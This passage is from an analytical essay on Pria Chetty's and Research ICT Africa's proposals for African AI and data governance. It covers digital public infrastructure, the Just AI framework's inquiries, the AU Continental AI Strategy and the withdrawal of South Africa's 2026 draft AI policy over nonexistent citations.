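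India also shows what can go wrong. Digital Watch's *WS #257 Data for Impact Equitable Sustainable DPI Data Governance* (2025) records another session that Chetty chaired on the day of the panel. A participant said that India's digital health system had made it easier for doctors to share patient data, but that people with leprosy or disabilities struggled to enrol in Aadhaar and people with HIV were staying out of the health system's records for fear of stigma. So a country can build popular DPI without strong data governance, but it may fail the people who most need the service. Chetty made a similar point in her opening remarks, saying that protection is only part of data governance and that how a state governs data determines whether DPI delivers on its promise.

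The next link, from DPI to local AI, is the least certain. Chetty and Timcke say Aadhaar shows how preferential access to data can help local innovators, but the study they cite is about the public value of combining several government services. Identity and payment systems mainly produce records of who people are and what they pay for. Those records could train a credit model, but they would be of little use to a developer who needs recorded speech in Wolof or labelled X-rays. That developer needs public bodies to release other kinds of data, so the disclosure rules Chetty stressed at the forum matter here too.

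Much of the infrastructure is also missing. Souhila Amazouz of the AU Commission told the session that 28 African countries had data exchanges, which let public systems share records, and that only nine of these worked in real time. Digital Watch's machine-written summary attributes the real-time figure to Chetty, but in the transcript Amazouz gives it.

Even where the systems exist, local developers may not be the ones who gain. Payal Malik, an economist who had written a policy brief on DPI with Chetty, pointed out that UPI is free for users, but the companies whose payment apps run on it harvest their data. Those companies can then use the data to move into lending. Because each new user makes a platform more valuable to everyone else on it, a few companies may end up with most of the market. Malik wanted contracts that limit what private operators may collect and keep access open to competitors.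 Chetty had raised the same risk in her opening and said that competition and consumer law would have to help prevent monopolies. Without such rules, DPI could increase the dependence that she and Timcke want it to reduce.

They base the last link, to trade, on the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) and its Digital Trade Protocol, which covers data flows between member states. They cite an International Trade Centre estimate that more trade within Africa could add $22 billion a year. The estimate covers trade in general, with farm products prominent, so it doesn't show what AI or DPI would add. Ratification is also lagging. Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (September 2026) reported that the organisation was still counting on Ghana and Kenya for the first ratifications of its key protocols.

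### The cost of entering AI development

Chetty and Timcke argue that it is "too expensive to enter AI development during the boom" and that Africa is too far behind to gain if the market falls. They put planned investment in AI data centres at more than $1 trillion and say that this spending, concentrated in the West, draws money away from infrastructure, education and health in poorer countries. A crash would also hurt developing economies, because nervous investors would pull back from them. They recommend digital public infrastructure (DPI) as a cheaper route to technological progress.

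The barrier is real for anyone who wants to train the largest models. Wairagala told the forum that Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data centre capacity. But the local AI that Chetty and Timcke favour doesn't require training a frontier model from scratch. A developer can adapt an openly released model to a language or task for a small fraction of the cost. That weakens the dilemma, though it helps their case for investing in local data.

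Their account of capital is also too simple. An investor who passes up a data centre in Texas won't necessarily pay for a clinic in Malawi. And a crash could make computing cheaper for latecomers, but they dismiss this possibility without explaining why. They don't say what DPI would cost. They want public repositories of AI models so that countries needn't depend on the big cloud companies, but somebody would have to pay for the computers that run the models.

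### Sovereignty without data localisation

Chetty and Timcke acknowledge that governments favour data localisation for reasons of privacy, security and economic development. They object to strict versions because these obstruct data flows between regions such as Africa and India. In their view, a country can be sovereign if it governs AI and digital public infrastructure well, trains its own experts, keeps its freedom to regulate, and has competitive markets and some ownership of infrastructure.

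This is right but incomplete. A server in the capital protects nobody if the regulator can't inspect it or penalise its owner, and separate data centres would be expensive for small countries. But their alternative depends on the institutions they say are missing. To govern data held abroad, a regulator has to get a foreign company to obey its orders, and Bah described how hard that is for a small state. A government in that position may want the servers at home so that at least something is within reach of its courts. Localisation is a poor substitute for enforcement, but governments will keep wanting it until regulators can act across borders. A narrow localisation requirement may still be worth the cost for very sensitive records, such as those on defence.

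Partnership with India also raises a question about sovereignty. *Africa's digital edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026) places India with China, the United States and South Korea among the powers competing to shape Africa's digital markets, and finds that African governments want a wider choice of suppliers. Chetty and Timcke speak of "strategic solidarity" between Africa and India, but also say that India could come to rely on Africa as a market for its exports. An African state that replaces an American platform with an Indian one benefits from gaining a second supplier, but still needs contracts that let it leave.

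### Planning ahead and testing rules

Chetty has also proposed ways for governments to make rules for technologies that are still changing, though only an announcement of this work appears to be public. Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty selected for Africa Foresight Network initiative* reports that the network chose her abstract, "Foresight-Driven Data Governance for Equitable Development", for its working paper series. The paper is about using scenario planning and regulatory sandboxes to shape data governance. In scenario planning, officials work out several plausible futures and check how a policy would hold up in each. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, before deciding how to regulate.

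African regulators have some practice with sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative (2025) counted 25 national sandboxes in 15 countries by October 2024, some of which had admitted up to seven rounds of companies. Most were in finance, where a regulator can test a payment service on a limited number of customers. Data governance is harder to test this way, because a leak or a discriminatory model can harm people who never agreed to take part. A sandbox for clinic data would need privacy safeguards and data protection authority staff with time to supervise it.

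## The Just AI framework and South Africa's unfinished AI policy

A state needs laws, mandates and money to govern AI, but it must also decide what it should try to achieve. Chetty addresses that question mainly in the *Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, which she wrote with Araba Sey, RIA's deputy director. The framework, which RIA launched in October 2025, offers policymakers, developers and researchers nine connected lines of questioning for designing and judging AI systems. Chetty and Sey treat justice as the basic quality that any such system must have.

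The project is older than Chetty's directorship. RIA held its first Just AI Conference in Cape Town in June 2024 and published the papers as *The future of AI in Africa must be just*. When the framework came out, Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa* quoted Chetty as saying "we have spent the past three years" on the problem. She had been director for about three months, so "we" must mean RIA. RIA's newsletter, *Grounding AI governance in justice*, contains nearly the same sentences without her name.

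### The nine inquiries

RIA's public summaries name five of the nine inquiries: structural inequality, data justice, economic justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. They also mention human rights and relational ethics among the subjects that researchers have studied with the framework, and these may be two of the other four. The summaries don't give the wording of the questions, but RIA's later articles and conference reports indicate what a policymaker or developer would have to ask under each heading:

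- Structural inequality: will the system repeat old exclusions? A lender training a model on past loans would check how it treats rural women, whom banks rarely served.
- Data justice: who controls the data, and whose knowledge is in it?
- Economic justice: who gets paid, and who keeps the profit? People who record their language for small fees may never own or use the resulting model.
- Democratic governance: can the public take part in the decision, get an explanation and hold someone to account?
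- Environmental sustainability: how much electricity and water will the system need, and who will go without?
- Human rights: does everyone involved in making and using the system keep their rights, including the workers who moderate content for it?
- Relational ethics: does the design take account of how people depend on and care for one another, and of local knowledge?

Research ICT Africa's unsigned article *Beyond fairness* (2026) argues that governance should start well before anyone checks a finished system for compliance. A ministry that asks about rural women before it buys a credit model can still decide not to buy it, whereas after the purchase it can only adjust the model.

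### Why justice and not only fairness

RIA describes a fairness approach as checking whether a system treats similar cases alike and whether its measurable bias has fallen. A justice approach also covers who builds the technology, who owns the infrastructure and who captures the value.

For example, the lender's model might predict repayment equally well for men and women, and so pass one common fairness test, while still rejecting most rural women because they have no borrowing history. A fairness test that compares approval rates would catch this, so RIA's contrast is too sharp. But no statistical test would show whether the women had any say in how the lender used the model, or whether the profits came back to their district.

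Chetty puts more weight on the past. She told Gentech News that justice "demands redress of historical harms and inequities", along with attention to where data and its value flow. This goes further than fairness, which a lender could achieve by correcting its model, without owing anything for the decades before. In that statement, she didn't say who should pay for the redress.

RIA also objects to the prevailing approaches because they are largely self-regulatory, come from the Global North and suit high-income countries. The objection to self-regulation is out of date, at least for Europe, where the AI Act is binding law. The objection that they suit high-income countries is stronger, because a rule that relies on well-funded auditors will do little in a country without them.

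### Data justice and privacy

Data justice began as a reaction against treating data mainly as a matter of individual privacy. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, an interim report, traces the first wave of scholarship to the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and the Global Data Justice project at Tilburg. These researchers thought data ethics focused too much on abstractions about the individual, and turned to inequality, discrimination and exploitation. RIA was involved in later work through its founder, Alison Gillwald, who co-led the data justice project of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, according to GPAI's *Data Justice in Practice*.

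Data justice can cover harms to groups that POPIA leaves out. Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* gives the example of farming tools whose advice draws on generations of Cameroonian farmers' knowledge of the seasons. RIA thinks it almost certain that those communities received no adequate credit or payment, though it names no product and traces no data. If the account is right, nobody's privacy has been violated and a law like POPIA gives the farmers no claim, but under a data justice approach the lack of adequate credit or payment at least counts as a loss.

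Deciding what should follow is much harder. Farmers in several countries may share the same knowledge, and someone has to decide who speaks for them and how to divide any payment. This difficulty doesn't arise in privacy law because each person can complain about their own personal data.

### How researchers have used the framework

RIA started a Just AI Lab in October 2025 to refine the framework by holding workshops with governments, companies and civil society, and by analysing national AI strategies. The framework's main test so far has been the second Just AI Conference, held in Johannesburg on 30 and 31 March 2026. According to Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference*, the organisers drew four themes from the nine inquiries: democracy, digital public infrastructure, the move from extraction to restoration, and relational ethics.

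Eighteen papers from the conference appeared in July as a collection, *AI governance grounded in justice*. They apply the framework to subjects including biometric identification, health data, AI policing, labour and Zimbabwe's digital public infrastructure. According to RIA, several argue that algorithms should not be judged on efficiency and technical performance alone, and that the public also needs explanations and oversight.

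The most practical results came when speakers responded to a question with a design. Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) describes a proposal by Melissa Omino, Leonida Mutuku, Mark Irura and Loise Mboo for a Kenyan language corpus, a shared store of text and speech for training models. The state would fund it, and the language communities would hold rights in it and receive a tiered share of the benefits. The designers would have to protect it for decades from governments that might shut it down and companies that might take control of it.

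Another speaker, Jonas Kgomo, proposed a "redress clause" for harms that come to light late, such as a misdiagnosis that nobody notices for twenty years. The clause would apply once people could observe the harm, without depending on a forecast made before the system's launch. It would also need evidence, and RIA's research fellows want the law to require traceable AI systems so that an investigator can find the fault and the party responsible. Keeping the necessary records for twenty years would be hard to reconcile with POPIA's limits on storing personal information.

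In August 2026, Research ICT Africa (RIA) added policy briefs on government procurement and on AI-enabled surveillance. Together, these applications show that researchers find the framework useful for organising their work. They are weaker evidence that it changes decisions, because they come from RIA's own staff, fellows and conference speakers. Stronger evidence would be a ministry altering or cancelling a system after working through the framework's inquiries, but RIA describes no such case in its accounts.

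### Trade-offs and binding force

Research ICT Africa's summaries of the Just AI framework do not rank its inquiries, so they give a government no guidance when the answers conflict. In its unsigned article *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, RIA wants regional centres that rent out AI chips, so that Africans can train their own models and keep the income. At the conference, Loise Ochanda worried that the development promised in Kenya's draft AI Bill depends on data centres that consume a lot of energy and water. A minister who applied the framework to a proposed data centre could therefore find it good on economic justice and bad on sustainability.

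No general framework could set the right trade-off between water and computing power for a whole continent, but one can help by exposing the conflict before anyone signs a contract. Someone with authority must then decide, and the framework does not give anyone that authority.

RIA's fellows accept that principles alone are too weak. Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown said that justice "must be operationalised through accountable institutions", and Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye called for binding instruments written into law.

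RIA makes three more specific proposals:

1. Treat AI decisions on matters such as welfare, policing and credit as "administrative action", so that they have to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair.
2. Create citizen-led councils with statutory power to suspend harmful systems and order their redesign.
3. Require impact assessments that communities lead and that draw on local knowledge.

The first is the most promising, because it relies on courts and legal tests that already exist. South Africa's Constitution gives people a right to lawful, reasonable and fair administrative action, and a welfare agency should not escape that duty by using software. A private bank that refuses a loan, however, is not normally exercising public power, so Parliament would have to extend the idea to banks or rely on consumer law.

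The councils would be riskier. RIA doesn't set out who would appoint their members or hear appeals, and a council that could halt a hospital's software would need technical staff and a clear division of responsibilities with the health regulator. Otherwise it would add to the overlapping mandates that already trouble African regulators.

Compulsory assessments would also cost money. Angella Ndaka, the conference's keynote speaker, warned that Kenya's bill could overregulate small African start-ups while global technology companies continued to face little accountability. RIA's assessments could have the same effect unless the requirement depended on how dangerous the system was and how large the firm was.

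These proposals address the complaint that the framework is not binding. They only partly address the complaint about trade-offs, because they would create bodies to make the choices but no rule for how those bodies should choose.

### The AU Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. Like the AU Data Policy Framework, it is guidance for member states. It aims to harness the benefits of AI, build capability, reduce risks, attract investment and encourage cooperation. RIA praises it for starting from Africa's own development priorities, and wants to extend it beyond managing risk to judging public value.

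Jake Okechukwu Effoduh reads the same document very differently. Effoduh (2026) argues in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* that the Strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria use outside models without adapting them enough to African legal traditions and ways of knowing. He calls this mimicry and thinks it preserves colonial hierarchies under the name of digital sovereignty. He would instead draw on community accountability, regional coordination and traditions such as Ubuntu, a philosophy that understands a person through their relationships with others.

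Effoduh and RIA want much the same thing but disagree about whether the AU has begun to deliver it. Borrowed rules can work. Many African privacy laws follow Europe's, and Ugandans have already used theirs against an abusive lender. A borrowed rule fails when it depends on institutions or habits that the borrower lacks, so critics and defenders of the Strategy would do better to argue about particular provisions than about their origins.

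RIA's fellows call the Strategy a strong foundation and say the problem is implementation. Chetty does not appear to have assessed it publicly under her own name.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's government first published a National AI Policy Framework with nine pillars, including talent and digital infrastructure. The Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* says officials meant it as a step towards a full policy or an AI Act, but found the framework's implementation plans unclear.

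The full draft policy followed on 10 April 2026, with two months for public comment. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as a set of principles, priorities and guidelines that would inform later legislation, not as binding rules. News24 journalists then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the policy. He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), and he promised consequences for those responsible.

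Formally withdrawing the draft took longer. The government announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the policy and set national standards on ethical use, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The notice that legally withdrew the draft is dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). That was two days after the comment period would have closed.

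In July the government changed direction and decided to issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. Malatsi said in September that a new draft would reach Cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. That means March 2027, months later than the government had first promised. The drafting team had a deadline of 30 November, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The public will not see the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, Whitehead (2026) noted in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

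In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told Members of Parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign of whether the drafters had met their deadline.

Chetty does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft or its withdrawal. RIA's closest remark was about the earlier framework. In its report on the March conference, RIA noted that the framework presents AI as a way to make South Africa a global leader, then warned that optimistic strategies often lack funding.

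### Three inquiries applied to the draft

The following illustration applies three of the inquiries to the April draft and the government's handling of it. It is not an assessment by Chetty, Sey or RIA.

Structural inequality comes first because, according to Baker McKenzie, the draft itself sought to address historical disadvantage. The test is whether the policy would help someone whom an automated system had wrongly refused a social grant. A set of principles would give her no new right to reasons or an appeal, so she would depend on POPIA and ordinary administrative law. A redraft could at least commit the government to legislating for those rights by a set date and name the department responsible.

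On environmental sustainability, the draft adopted a principle of intergenerational equity, meaning that AI should serve future generations as well as present ones. Deputy President Paul Mashatile expected the policy to lead to strategies for manufacturing, energy and transport. These aims could conflict if new data centres compete with factories and households for electricity. For the principle to have any effect, the policy would have to require developers to disclose their expected power and water use before they get approval, and it would have to name an official who could refuse that approval.

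The policy process has a mixed record on democratic governance. The April draft was open for public comment, and public scrutiny exposed its false references within about two weeks. The redraft has so far been less open. Cabinet normally approves a policy before publishing it, but after such a failure the department could have released its list of sources early for outsiders to check.

The department could have found the draft's worst fault without any of the inquiries by looking up the references, but nobody there did so in time. A department that can't check its own references will struggle to inspect a company's model, so the episode supports Chetty's argument about weak institutions more directly than it supports the case for a justice framework.

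### Guidelines or enforceable rules

The July plan has advantages. A banking regulator understands credit models better than a general AI office would, and a health regulator understands the harm a diagnostic error can do. Sector bodies can also revise guidelines faster than Parliament can amend a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Small firms would avoid some of the compliance costs that worried Ndaka in Kenya.

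But guidelines work only when companies and departments choose to follow them, or when a regulator can use other powers to enforce them. How well people were protected would depend on the sector in which they were harmed. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice belongs to no single sector, so each regulator could reasonably leave it to the others.

Some politicians want more than guidelines. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, told an industry symposium in July that good governance would give a country an advantage in AI and need not hold back innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime*). In November MPs were considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules in*, also wants the government to include rules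 from the start.

It would be better to split regulation between a short statute and sector regulators. The statute could cover decisions that seriously affect people, such as those on grants, policing, medical treatment and credit. It would give them the right to be told that a machine was involved, to get reasons, and to appeal to a human who can reverse the result. Sector regulators could handle the rest through guidelines, with lighter duties for small firms whose products pose little danger. This would put RIA's administrative-justice proposal into practice without waiting for new citizen councils.

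South Africa is unlikely to have such a statute soon. Even if Cabinet approves the redraft in March 2027, the public still has to comment on it, and Parliament would need to pass a separate bill before any of its principles became enforceable. Until then, South Africans harmed by an AI system will have to rely on laws written for other purposes.
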